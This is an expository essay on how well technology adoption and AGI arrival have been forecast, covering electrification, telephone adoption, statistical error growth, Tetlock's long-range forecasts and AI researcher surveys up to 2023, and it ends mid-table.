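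The main benefit of electric power in factories came from rearranging the work. Without overhead drive shafts, a factory could place machines in the order of production, run cranes above them and spread out on a single floor. As early as 1901, the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30% or more with the same machines and workers. Salesmen had promised savings on coal, and the other gains surprised their customers. But an owner could get the full benefit only in a new or rebuilt factory, and David thought it took time to train enough architects and electrical engineers to design such factories. Power from the utilities also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914.

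The gains were large when they came. For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output grew less than 1 percentage point a year faster than the labour and capital used to produce it. From 1919 to 1929, the difference was more than 5 points a year. David and Wright attribute this partly to electricity and partly to changes in the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, real wages were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, and employers had become choosier about whom they hired and kept workers longer.

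A forecaster could have known in 1900 that electric motors worked, and by 1901 that they raised output, and still have been wrong by twenty years about when most factories would use them.

### Uses that nobody planned

A forecast of demand depends on knowing what people will use a product for, and inventors often guess wrong. Thomas Edison sold the phonograph for office dictation, and when he began selling it to the public, he still thought people would want to make recordings. A rival, the Victor Talking Machine Company, sold a machine that could only play records, offered plenty of songs, and won the market. The companies that launched videotex expected people to pay for information and treated messages between users as a minor extra. Messaging did moderately well, but the information service failed almost everywhere.

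Videotex succeeded in France, unlike in other countries. Carey and Elton attribute this to government subsidy, but Feenberg, in *From Information to Communication*, credits "social inventions", since the technology the French used was also available in countries where videotex failed. They could both be right, because a subsidy can put terminals into homes, but people still have to find something they like doing with them.

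The telephone is a more encouraging case, because some people foresaw its spread well. In March 1878, two months after the first commercial exchange opened, Alexander Graham Bell wrote to British investors describing a system of wires that would join homes, shops and factories through a central office. He expected other wires to connect the central offices of different cities. Companies later built a network much like the one he described. Carey and Elton think Bell would have done badly if he had forecast demand, because he expected people to use the telephone for concerts, sermons and important business conversations. That seems too harsh, since business calls were a large part of its early use, but he did put less weight on ordinary conversation.

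In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool reviewed early predictions about the telephone and concluded that the best came from people who considered the market as well as the technology. By this standard, even William Preece's notorious remark to a parliamentary committee in 1879 looks reasonable. Preece, an engineer at the British Post Office, said Britain needed telephones less than America did because it had plenty of messenger boys. In 1914 the United States had about ten telephones for every hundred people, and Britain had fewer than two. Cheap messengers were only one reason for this difference, but Preece's assessment held for thirty years before proving wrong over the following century.

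Telephone companies were slow to see how people wanted to use their product. The sociologist Claude Fischer found that they promoted it for business and household errands, and that until the 1920s many managers saw chatting as a nuisance.

McKinsey's mobile phone forecast seems to have failed for a similar reason. According to Carey and Elton, the analysts thought of the mobile phone mainly as a tool for emergency calls. On that assumption, a forecast of 900,000 subscribers might have been reasonable. They did not foresee that people would use it to say they were running late, or that teenagers would treat it as something to wear. The transistor also went far beyond its expected role of replacing vacuum tubes in radios.

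These cases suggest why some adoption forecasts are too low even though most are too high. A forecaster who has one use in mind overestimates demand if people reject that use, and underestimates it if they find other uses.

### How long adoption takes

When a technology does succeed, the share of people using it tends to follow an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches a ceiling. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

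share in year t = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here m is the year in which half of the eventual users have adopted the technology, and r is the growth rate. The curve is easier to understand in terms of odds, meaning the number of users divided by the number of people who have yet to adopt. The odds grow by a factor of e^r every year. They are 1 to 9 at 10% use and 9 to 1 at 90%, so they have to grow 81-fold. The natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.4, so going from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4 divided by r years, which is 22 years at a growth rate of 0.2 a year and 44 years at 0.1.

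The factory figures fit this curve quite well, except at the start. A logistic curve drawn through 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929 has a growth rate of about 0.12 per year, so going from 10% to 90% would take about 37 years. It gives 52% for 1919, close to the actual figure, but 9% for 1899, when the true share was under 5%.

Adoption looks more predictable than it is because a logistic curve is easy to fit afterwards. Suppose that 1% of households have a product today and that all of them will eventually have it. In twenty years, 7% will have it if the growth rate is 0.1 per year, 36% if it is 0.2, and 80% if it is 0.3. A forecaster with only a year or two of early sales data could hardly tell these rates apart.

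The share of people who will eventually adopt a product is also uncertain. Television reached 98% of American households, but cable television seems to have stopped at about two-thirds. Adoption doesn't always rise smoothly, either. The share of American homes with a telephone fell from about 42% in 1929 to 31% in 1933, as families gave theirs up during the Depression. And before a product takes off, forecasters can't tell from its adoption curve whether it will. Carey and Elton report that attempts to forecast demand at that stage using the theory of how innovations spread have failed.

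In a 2010 paper, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated when each of 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, arrived in each of 166 countries. On average, a country began using a technology 45 years after its invention, but newer technologies arrived faster. The average lag was more than a century for steamships and only about 15 years for mobile phones and personal computers.

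Adoption lags have therefore shortened a great deal, but they measure only when a country starts to use a technology, and widespread use can come much later. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies, while falling further behind in how intensively they used them.

The 15 technologies were also all successes, so their average leaves out products that never caught on and those that failed for decades before succeeding. The videophone, for example, took about half a century to get from AT&T's booths to everyday use.

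## Is there a limit to foresight at about fifty years?

Forecasts tend to get less reliable as they look further ahead because errors in a trend grow, assumptions fail, people make discoveries that nobody could have described, and forecasters rarely learn whether they were right. None of these problems begins at fifty years, which is as far as Gordon and Helmer asked their panels to look in 1964, and how fast the problems grow depends on the subject. But evidence becomes very scarce at about that point, because hardly anyone has scored forecasts that look further ahead.

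### How errors in a trend grow

Many technologies get cheaper at a fairly steady percentage rate, so a forecaster can extend the trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which changes each year by a fixed trend amount plus a random shock with a standard deviation of K. The price of solar modules fell by about 10% a year and K was 0.15, so a year's change often missed the trend by 10 or 15 percentage points.

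Suppose a forecaster has m years of data and looks h years ahead. The shocks of those h years add up, and because they are independent, their total has a variance of K²h. The forecaster also has to estimate the trend from m noisy years, which gives an error of about K/√m a year. That error repeats every year, so after h years it contributes a variance of K²h²/m. Adding the two variances and taking the square root gives the standard error of the forecast:

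standard error = K√(h + h²/m)

This is an error in the logarithm of the cost, so it corresponds to multiplying or dividing the cost by a factor. The table uses K = 0.15 and 20 years of data.

| Horizon | One standard error | The same, if shocks come in runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | a factor of 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 20 years | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 50 years | 7 | 15 |
| 100 years | 39 | about 150 |

If the central forecast for fifty years ahead is $1, the simple formula gives about a two in three chance that the true cost will be between 14 cents and $7.

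Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies by making forecasts from each past year, using the previous few years of data, and comparing them with what happened next. In 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, the errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because shocks come in runs, so one year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. The last column of the table applies their correction for this. The rows for 50 and 100 years are extrapolations well beyond the horizons they tested.

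The error grows smoothly, with no break at fifty years. If the formula has a natural boundary, it is where the forecast horizon, h, equals the length of the record, m. At that point the two sources of error are the same size, and beyond it uncertainty about the true trend contributes more error than the shocks do. This boundary falls at fifty years only when there are 50 years of data. Lengthening the record from 20 to 50 years also reduces the error factor at fifty years from 7 to 4.5.

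How much an error of a factor of 7 matters depends on the question. If a cost has been falling by 10% a year, the simple formula gives a 96% chance that it will be lower in ten years and a 99% chance that it will be lower in fifty, because the expected fall grows faster than the error. But the fall over fifty years could easily be 20-fold or 1,000-fold, so people can forecast the direction of a cost much further ahead than the cost itself.

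All of this assumes that the underlying trend stays the same. Farmer and Lafond note that computers have improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over fifty years or less. Switching to Wright's law, which ties costs to the total number of units ever produced instead of to time, would not help much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the two methods' errors usually have the same sign and a similar size, so agreement between them is only weak evidence that a forecast is right.

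### When several assumptions have to hold

Most forecasts depend on unstated assumptions, for example that there will be no major war, that a key material will stay cheap or that governments will allow the technology. Suppose a forecast needs five assumptions to hold, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing in any year. The chance that all five last for h years is 0.99 to the power of 5h. The middle row of the table shows the result, and the other rows use different yearly risks.

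| Yearly chance that each assumption fails | All five hold for 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| 1% | 61% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 8% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Fifty years looks like a sensible limit if the risk is 1%, but that figure is only an illustration, and nobody knows the true one for most assumptions. At 0.1%, the forecast is more likely than not to survive a century, and at 5% it will probably fail within three years.

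The calculation may also be too pessimistic. Assumptions often fail together. If a single event with a 1% yearly chance would break all five, they have a 61% chance of surviving fifty years instead of 8%. A forecast can come true even if one of its assumptions fails. Wells thought motor roads would probably need an entirely new surface, but countries built motorways without one.

### Discoveries that nobody can describe yet

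The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history. He reasoned that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history, and that no scientific method can predict what we will come to know, because anyone who could say exactly what a future discovery will be would already have made it. Nobody can therefore predict the part of history that depends on new knowledge.

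This argument is convincing about the content of discoveries. Nobody in 1900 could have explained how a transistor works without inventing it. But a forecaster may need to predict only that someone will solve a problem, not how. The RAND panels of 1964 correctly expected organ transplants to become common, even though nobody had yet discovered the drug that did most to stop patients' bodies from rejecting the organs. Popper himself accepted that some social predictions are possible.

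His argument also doesn't set a limit in years, because next year's discovery is as hard to describe as one a century away. A longer horizon matters because it leaves time for more discoveries, and for inventions that build on them. After enough of these changes, a forecaster may lack words for the things that matter most. For example, the Japanese experts who described online shopping and electronic libraries had no word for the internet.

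An experiment with a language model gives a rough idea of how quickly one generation's view of the world goes out of date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model on English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals. They then measured how improbable nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were according to the model. Improbability was higher for events after 1930, rose especially sharply for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the model describes 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels.

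If the levelling off means that the model had no useful information left, then knowledge of the world in 1930 stopped helping after about thirty or forty years. But the result is weak evidence for that. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that some later text slipped into the training data and gave the model a few details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. This probably makes the 1930s and 1940s look more predictable than they should, and the jump in the 1950s look sharper. The measure also depends on vocabulary, so an unfamiliar word could make an event look improbable even if people in 1930 half expected it.

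### Forecasters who never see the result

Long-range forecasters have less chance to learn from their mistakes than weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether it rained. A forty-year-old who makes a fifty-year forecast will be ninety when it can be checked. Herman Kahn died in 1983, seventeen years before the date he had given for his hundred innovations.

This problem also grows gradually. Someone who makes 25-year forecasts might see one or two sets come due in a career, which is too few to learn much from. Fifty years is a little longer than most careers, so at about that distance forecasters stop getting feedback on their own forecasts. An institution can last longer, as Japan's survey programme has, but then the results teach different people from those who made the forecasts. Missing feedback makes long-range forecasting harder to learn without making the world any less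 predictable.

### Does forecasting fail after five years?

Philip Tetlock started studying forecasts early enough to score some 25-year ones himself. Yet people often cite his earlier work to claim that expert forecasts are useless beyond five years. He encouraged this reading in *Superforecasting* (2015), where he and Dan Gardner wrote that in his earlier research the accuracy of experts "declined toward chance five years out".

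That research, published in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), compared forecasts for the next one or two years with longer ones, mostly for three to five years. Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found that the two groups differed less than he had expected. The gap in the table is the difference between the probabilities people stated and how often the events happened.

| Forecasters | Average gap, 1–2 years | Average gap, mostly 3–5 years | Variation in outcomes predicted, 1–2 years | Variation in outcomes predicted, mostly 3–5 years |
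|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 15 points | 16 points | 16% | 13% |
| Non-experts | 15 points | 14 points | 14% | 13% |

The experts predicted little of what happened even one or two years ahead, and only slightly less three to five years ahead. The non-experts' probabilities were a little closer to the truth at the longer range. By 2005 only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, and none of the 25-year ones, so the book could not show how accuracy changes after five years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*.

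Tetlock's later forecasting tournament doesn't settle the matter either, because most of its questions closed within six months. Muehlhauser points out that its superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy on short-range questions, were about as accurate a year before a question closed as four months before. If that pattern continued, their accuracy would fall slowly over longer ranges, but a year is a short period from which to guess about decades.

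### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years later

The 2024 paper scores forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. Participants estimated the chance that each country on a list would officially declare itself a nuclear power, after at least one verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that various borders would change or that a region would break away. The 1988 group had 13 forecasters, including four experts on nuclear weapons. The 1997 group had 34, including eleven experts on nuclear weapons and nine on borders and secession.

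The table shows their average Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate rule assigns every country or border the same probability, equal to the share that actually changed, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Question and horizon | Experts | Non-experts | Base-rate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
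| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The experts on nuclear weapons kept their advantage over non-experts for the full 25 years. They had given countries that declared themselves nuclear powers within that time an average chance of 72% of doing so, compared with 52% from non-experts. They had given the other countries 9%, compared with 13%. In forecasts about borders, expertise made no difference and errors grew about two and a half times as fast, though both groups still slightly beat the base-rate rule at 25 years.

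Tetlock and colleagues plausibly explain the difference by noting that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas no comparable science explains why borders move. But the evidence is thin, because only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers (India, Pakistan and North Korea), so the experts' advantage depends heavily on their forecasts for those three. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Beating the base-rate rule is also a weak test of skill, because the rule treats Sweden as at least as likely as Pakistan to test a bomb.

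The forecasters also tended to underestimate how quickly risk builds up. If an event has a 10% chance of happening within five years and the risk stays the same, it has a 41% chance of happening within 25. Most forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance within five years raised that figure too little for longer periods. The experts on nuclear weapons came closest to the correct arithmetic.

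In 1997 Tetlock also asked for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, up to a century ahead.

| Period from 1997 | Experts on nuclear weapons | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The experts have the better score so far because they gave lower chances than the non-experts for the first 25 years and no such attack took place. This doesn't help us judge the longer forecasts, since the two groups almost agree on those. The fifty-year question will resolve in 2047 and the hundred-year question in 2097, unless someone uses a nuclear weapon sooner. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if an attack had happened by 2007, the experts would have scored worse than the non-experts. The experts' better score therefore depends on a single outcome and may be due to luck.

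### What stays predictable for longer

Population changes slowly, and much of its future can be predicted from the people alive now. Everyone who will be over fifty in fifty years has already been born, and the number of thirty-year-olds in twenty years depends mainly on the number of ten-year-olds today. Muehlhauser quotes a 1980 forecast that put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, about 4% too high. Even so, the RAND panel of experts was further off in 1964, with a figure 16% too low.

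Errors in population forecasts also grow much more slowly than errors in forecasts of technology costs. A forecast that sets annual growth half a percentage point too high will overestimate the population by about 5% after ten years, 28% after fifty and 65% after a hundred. After fifty years, most of the people alive will have been born since the forecast was made, so the forecast total depends heavily on guesses about birth rates. This turnover may be the best argument for a natural limit near fifty years, but it applies only to population, and even there the change is gradual.

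Some prices have stayed in the same range for even longer. Farmer and Lafond found that the price of coal, adjusted for inflation, had moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years without any long-term trend. When they wrote, coal cost about what it had in 1890. A forecast of "no change" made in 1890 would have been close after more than a century, but a forecaster at the time could not have been sure that coal's price would stay steady. Forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States, by contrast, were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

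### Tests at fifty years

The most direct test of a fifty-year limit comes from economics. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2024) used six simple statistical models to forecast the averages of ten quantities, including population growth, inflation and interest rates, over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. The data covered about 150 years and up to 18 countries. Each forecast was a range that should contain the true average 68% of the time.

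Some of the models did reasonably well at 10 and 25 years. For quantities that tend to return to a long-run average, such as economic growth, one of the better models had forecast ranges that typically contained the actual value 61 to 80% of the time at 10 years and 53 to 78% at 25 years. For quantities that don't, such as interest rates, the best model projected that the current level would continue. At 50 years, none of the six models was well calibrated for either kind of quantity.

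Lunsford and West tested nothing between 25 and 50 years, so their result doesn't establish a limit at fifty years. The models could have begun to fail at thirty. They also had very few independent cases. Their fifty-year forecasts of economic growth begin with one for 1919 to 1968 and end with one for 1971 to 2020, and they overlap so much that the data contain only two separate fifty-year periods. The first includes the Depression and the Second World War, which hit many of the countries at once. A model whose ranges are too narrow may also still provide useful information, and widening the ranges might correct it.

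The 2024 paper on nuclear weapons and borders also contains a figure of about fifty years. Tetlock and colleagues fitted curves to the forecast errors at 5, 10 and 25 years and extended them to a century. In this projection, just after fifty years, forecasts of border changes would become no better than answering "50%" to every question. Experts' forecasts about nuclear weapons would still be comfortably better than that at a hundred years.

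This is not good evidence of a limit either. The type of curve they used always rises towards the worst possible score of 1, so whatever the data, it must eventually pass 0.25, the score for always answering "50%". Always answering "50%" is also a very weak baseline for rare events. Someone who knows only how often borders change should expect to score 0.25 or better, and at 25 years the base-rate rule scored 0.17. Forecasters could therefore have lost all their useful knowledge of particular borders well before the curve reaches 0.25.

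There is also no general reason to expect the same limit for every subject. *On the Limits of Prediction* (2026) measures how much the best possible forecast can improve on a baseline that ignores current conditions. For a broad class of processes, this advantage eventually shrinks to zero, but how fast and how steadily it shrinks depends on the process. It takes weeks for weather and decades for population.

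Fifty years is therefore better understood as a rule of thumb than as a boundary. It is a reasonable warning about the price of a new technology and probably far too generous for a forecast of who will be using it. The evidence does get very thin at about that distance:

| Source | Longest horizon scored |
|---|---|
| Farmer and Lafond | 20 years in the main test |
| Tetlock and colleagues | 25 years |
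| Mullins | 36 years |
| Lunsford and West | 50 years |
| Watkins's predictions | 100 years |

Mullins found that hit rates barely fell as forecasts looked further ahead, up to 36 years. Beyond fifty years, the record consists mostly of predictions by individual writers such as Watkins. He left no similar list of predictions for 1910 or 1950, so we can't tell how much of his inaccuracy came from looking so far ahead.

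## What dates for AGI had been forecast by 2022?

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in "about fifty years' time" computers would do so well that an average interrogator "will not have more than 70 per cent. chance of making the right identification" after five minutes. He thought they would need about a billion binary digits of storage, or 125 megabytes.

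By 2000 ordinary home computers had far more storage than that, but no program came close to passing the test. In 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy convinced 33% of the judges at an event in London. Many researchers dismissed the result, because judges will forgive odd answers from a child writing in a foreign language. If it counts, Turing was off by fourteen years, and his forecast was correct under Mullins's 30% rule, which allows an error of fifteen years either way over a fifty-year horizon. Turing did not expect a machine to match people in every way by 2000. In a 1952 BBC discussion, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred.

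Herbert Simon, an American economist and AI pioneer, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines "will be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". By 1985 companies were using expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to narrow jobs such as checking the parts in a computer order, but no machine could do most of the work people did.

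In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, who had co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as predicting that "in from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him. No such machine existed by 1978, and Britain had by then cut its funding for AI research after a scathing official review.

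People remember these forecasts partly because they failed so badly. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* collects 23 failed forecasts about AI and automation, one per forecaster, and all but one expected things too soon. A collection of failures can't show what most researchers thought, however. A poll from the time suggests that most were far more cautious than Simon or Minsky.

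In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build computers with the intelligence of an adult human. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, give the results as 0% for five years, 1% for ten, 17% for twenty, 19% for fifty and 25% for more than fifty. These figures add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people, not percentages. Either way, the median answer was fifty years, or about 2022.

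Attendees at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research were even more doubtful. Of the 123 people who voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% chose "never" and another 41% chose "more than 50 years".

### Always twenty years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the common joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away, using 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human mental abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

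Forecasters' dates often differed by fifty years, but 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put AI 16 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala suggest a cynical explanation: a date about twenty years away makes the forecaster's work seem important but is too distant to embarrass them during their career. They found little support for the idea that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 forecasters whose lifespan they could estimate gave a date within five years of their expected death.

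Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a spreadsheet column as showing whether the forecaster was an expert, when it recorded whether the prediction rested on expert authority. Several people, including Ray Kurzweil, were in both the expert and non-expert groups.

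Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. He thought that every group except the last still clearly tended to choose dates in that range. The AGI researchers did, but 27% is weak evidence of such a tendency among other AI researchers, especially since 23% of their predictions were for more than 75 years ahead.

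Repeatedly predicting AI in "twenty years" isn't necessarily irrational, either. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI depends on a breakthrough with a 3.4% chance of happening each year. The breakthrough then has about a 50% chance of happening within twenty years, and if it doesn't happen this year, the forecaster should say "twenty years" again next year.

Fifteen of the 95 predictions gave dates that had passed by 2012. All fifteen were necessarily wrong, because nobody had built human-level AI by then. These failures show that some people expected AI too soon, but they are little help in judging the predictions with later dates.

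Published predictions also probably lean early. AI Impacts gives two reasons: people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become experts in it, and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. A survey can reduce this publication bias by asking people who would not otherwise have made a forecast.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, and 170 of the 549 people they contacted replied. They asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

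The median year for a 50% chance was 2040 among people who had attended AGI conferences, 2048 among people at a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 among both members of a Greek AI association and the hundred most-cited AI researchers. This is why people often quote the result as 2040 to 2050. The mean was 2081, much later, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers pulled it up. Seven people said the chance would never reach 50%, and the averages don't include their answers.

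Walsh (2017) objected in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that only 29 of the respondents were leading experts, while 72 came from the AGI conferences. The AGI group had the highest response rate, at 65%, compared with 29% for the most-cited researchers. This imbalance makes the overall median slightly too early as a summary of expert opinion. If each group counted equally, the average of their medians would be 2047.

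In 2016 AI Impacts and its collaborators asked about their own, much stricter version of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2061. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reported a 2019 survey about machines able to do almost all economically relevant tasks. New respondents gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2060. In the same survey, shortly before the rapid progress of the 2020s, researchers who had also answered in 2016 moved their date for HLMI from 2062 to 2076.

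AI Impacts repeated its survey between June and August 2022 (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). It contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two major machine learning conferences and got 738 responses (17%). Not everyone was asked every question, and the combined date for HLMI comes from 461 respondents.

Each of these people gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The analysts fitted a curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points to estimate the probability that person would give for HLMI by any given year. They then averaged the curves. If one researcher gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2050 and another gives it 10%, the combined chance is 50%. A combined forecast of 50% can come from people who are all unsure or from people who are confident but disagree.

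The averaged curve reached 50% after 36.6 years. Counting from 2022, this gives 2059, the date in the original report and in much of the press coverage. When Grace and colleagues analysed their next survey, they changed some of the code and cleaned the older data more carefully. The same answers then gave 2060, as they explain in a footnote.

Between 2016 and 2022, the date researchers forecast moved only from 2061 to 2059, or to 2060 in the later analysis, so they had hardly changed their minds. AI Impacts described the timeline as about eight years shorter because the expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years had passed between the two forecasts.

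### Metaculus and Samotsvety

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast answers to questions and revise their forecasts later. It combines the forecasts and scores them. By 2022 it had two main questions about AGI, each with four tests that a single system must pass. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* sets out the tests for the weaker version, which the site calls "weakly general" AI.

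| Type of test | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind needed for the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on sentences that take common sense to understand, such as working out whom "he" refers to | Average 90% on exam questions from many subjects, with at least 75% in each |
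| Maths or programming | Match the top quarter of students in the SAT maths exam, using pictures of the pages | Solve 90% of a set of job-interview programming problems at the first attempt |
| Games or physical work | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from instructions |

The system also has to be unified enough to explain what it is doing, so a bundle of separate programs would not count.

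The tests on the weaker list are supposed to be easy for a typical graduate, but a system could pass all four and still be unable to do most jobs. Another system could do the work of a good lawyer and still fail the list because it couldn't get through a 1984 video game. The stronger list is closer to what most people mean by AGI. Almost no individual could meet its exam standard, though it requires only one kind of physical work.

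According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, Metaculus forecasters in early 2020 expected a system to pass the weaker of two sets of tests for AGI in about 2050, though only about twenty people had answered at first. By around the spring of 2022, the forecast was October 2042 for the weaker tests and mid-2057 for the stronger ones. On 31 October 2022, the dates were 2028 and 2040 respectively, according to a post Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute.

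Both dates therefore moved about fifteen years closer in roughly six months, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Participants in a forecasting tournament that ended in October linked the change to new models such as the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. That is plausible, but people who revised a date by fifteen years in six months were probably not very sure of the original date. The survey of researchers, taken in the middle of this period, shows no such jump.

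Metaculus users also underestimated how much the site's own forecasts would change. In *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first ...*, Tamay (2020) asked users to predict the date for AGI that the site's best forecasters would give in July 2022. The 81 people who answered predicted May 2035, but the best forecasters gave June 2030.

Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with a strong record in competitions, published its estimates in January 2023. It defined AGI as a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% who can consult experts on various topics. Hadshar reports that the group gave this a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Grace and colleagues list its median as 2043.

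Other forecasts from these years fall within the same broad range. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model put transformative AI in the early 2050s, and Karnofsky's 2021 estimate was about 2060.

### How the wording changed the answers

Respondents to the 2022 survey gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, but gave full automation of labour (FAOL) a 50% chance only by 2164. The dates are 104 years apart even though the two descriptions are similar.

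Apart from respondents confusing feasibility with adoption, Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science. Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read about occupations, but not when they read about tasks. And before answering about FAOL, they had to give dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last automated.

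The assumption about disruption can hardly explain a gap of a century, unless researchers expected a catastrophe that would stop science for decades. The list of jobs seems a more likely explanation. Someone who has just pictured a robot performing surgery may think of obstacles they would not consider when asked about "every task". A survey could test this by giving half of the respondents the list of jobs before the question about HLMI.

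The survey's well-known figure of 37 years leaves out the answers about full automation of labor (FAOL). Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, called the omission biased, and AI Impacts warned that the figure would be lower than an overall estimate from the survey. People who quoted the figure often left out this warning.

The format of the question also changed the answers. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the probability of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

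In the 2023 survey, respondents who were asked for years gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years (by 2040), while those asked for probabilities gave a 50% chance within 34 years (by 2057). The 2016 and 2022 surveys had shown a difference in the same direction. Logically, the format of the question should make no difference, because a person who expects a 50% chance within 17 years must think the chance within 20 years is at least 50%.

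Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give each equal weight. Being asked for the chance of something dramatic within ten or twenty years may make people cautious, whereas being asked when that chance will reach 50% may encourage them to assume that it will. Researchers were assigned to the formats at random, so the difference can't come from optimists choosing one of them. It shows that many respondents had no firm date in mind before they saw the question.

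In 2023, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI about eleven years earlier than the rest.

### The 2023 revision

In October 2023, 2,778 researchers answered the next survey. Their combined forecast for HLMI was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in 2022, and for FAOL it was 2116, 48 years earlier. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the HLMI date had moved by only one year.

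Both surveys used both formats, so the difference between formats can't explain the change. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but authors from the added venues gave almost the same date for HLMI as the others. The most likely explanation is that ChatGPT and GPT-4, which came out between the surveys, changed researchers' minds.

Their forecasts for single tasks changed much less than their forecast for HLMI, which moved by thirteen years. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year. Researchers already expected most of the tasks within about ten years, so those dates had little room to move.

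The revision for FAOL is harder to interpret. The forecast date moved from 2138 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022, then fell to 2116. Only 97 people answered that question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so part of these swings may be due to chance.

The table gives the main forecasts, with the results of the AI Impacts surveys as Grace and colleagues report them in their latest analysis.

| Source | Date of forecast | Definition | Year of 50% chance | Spread or recent change |
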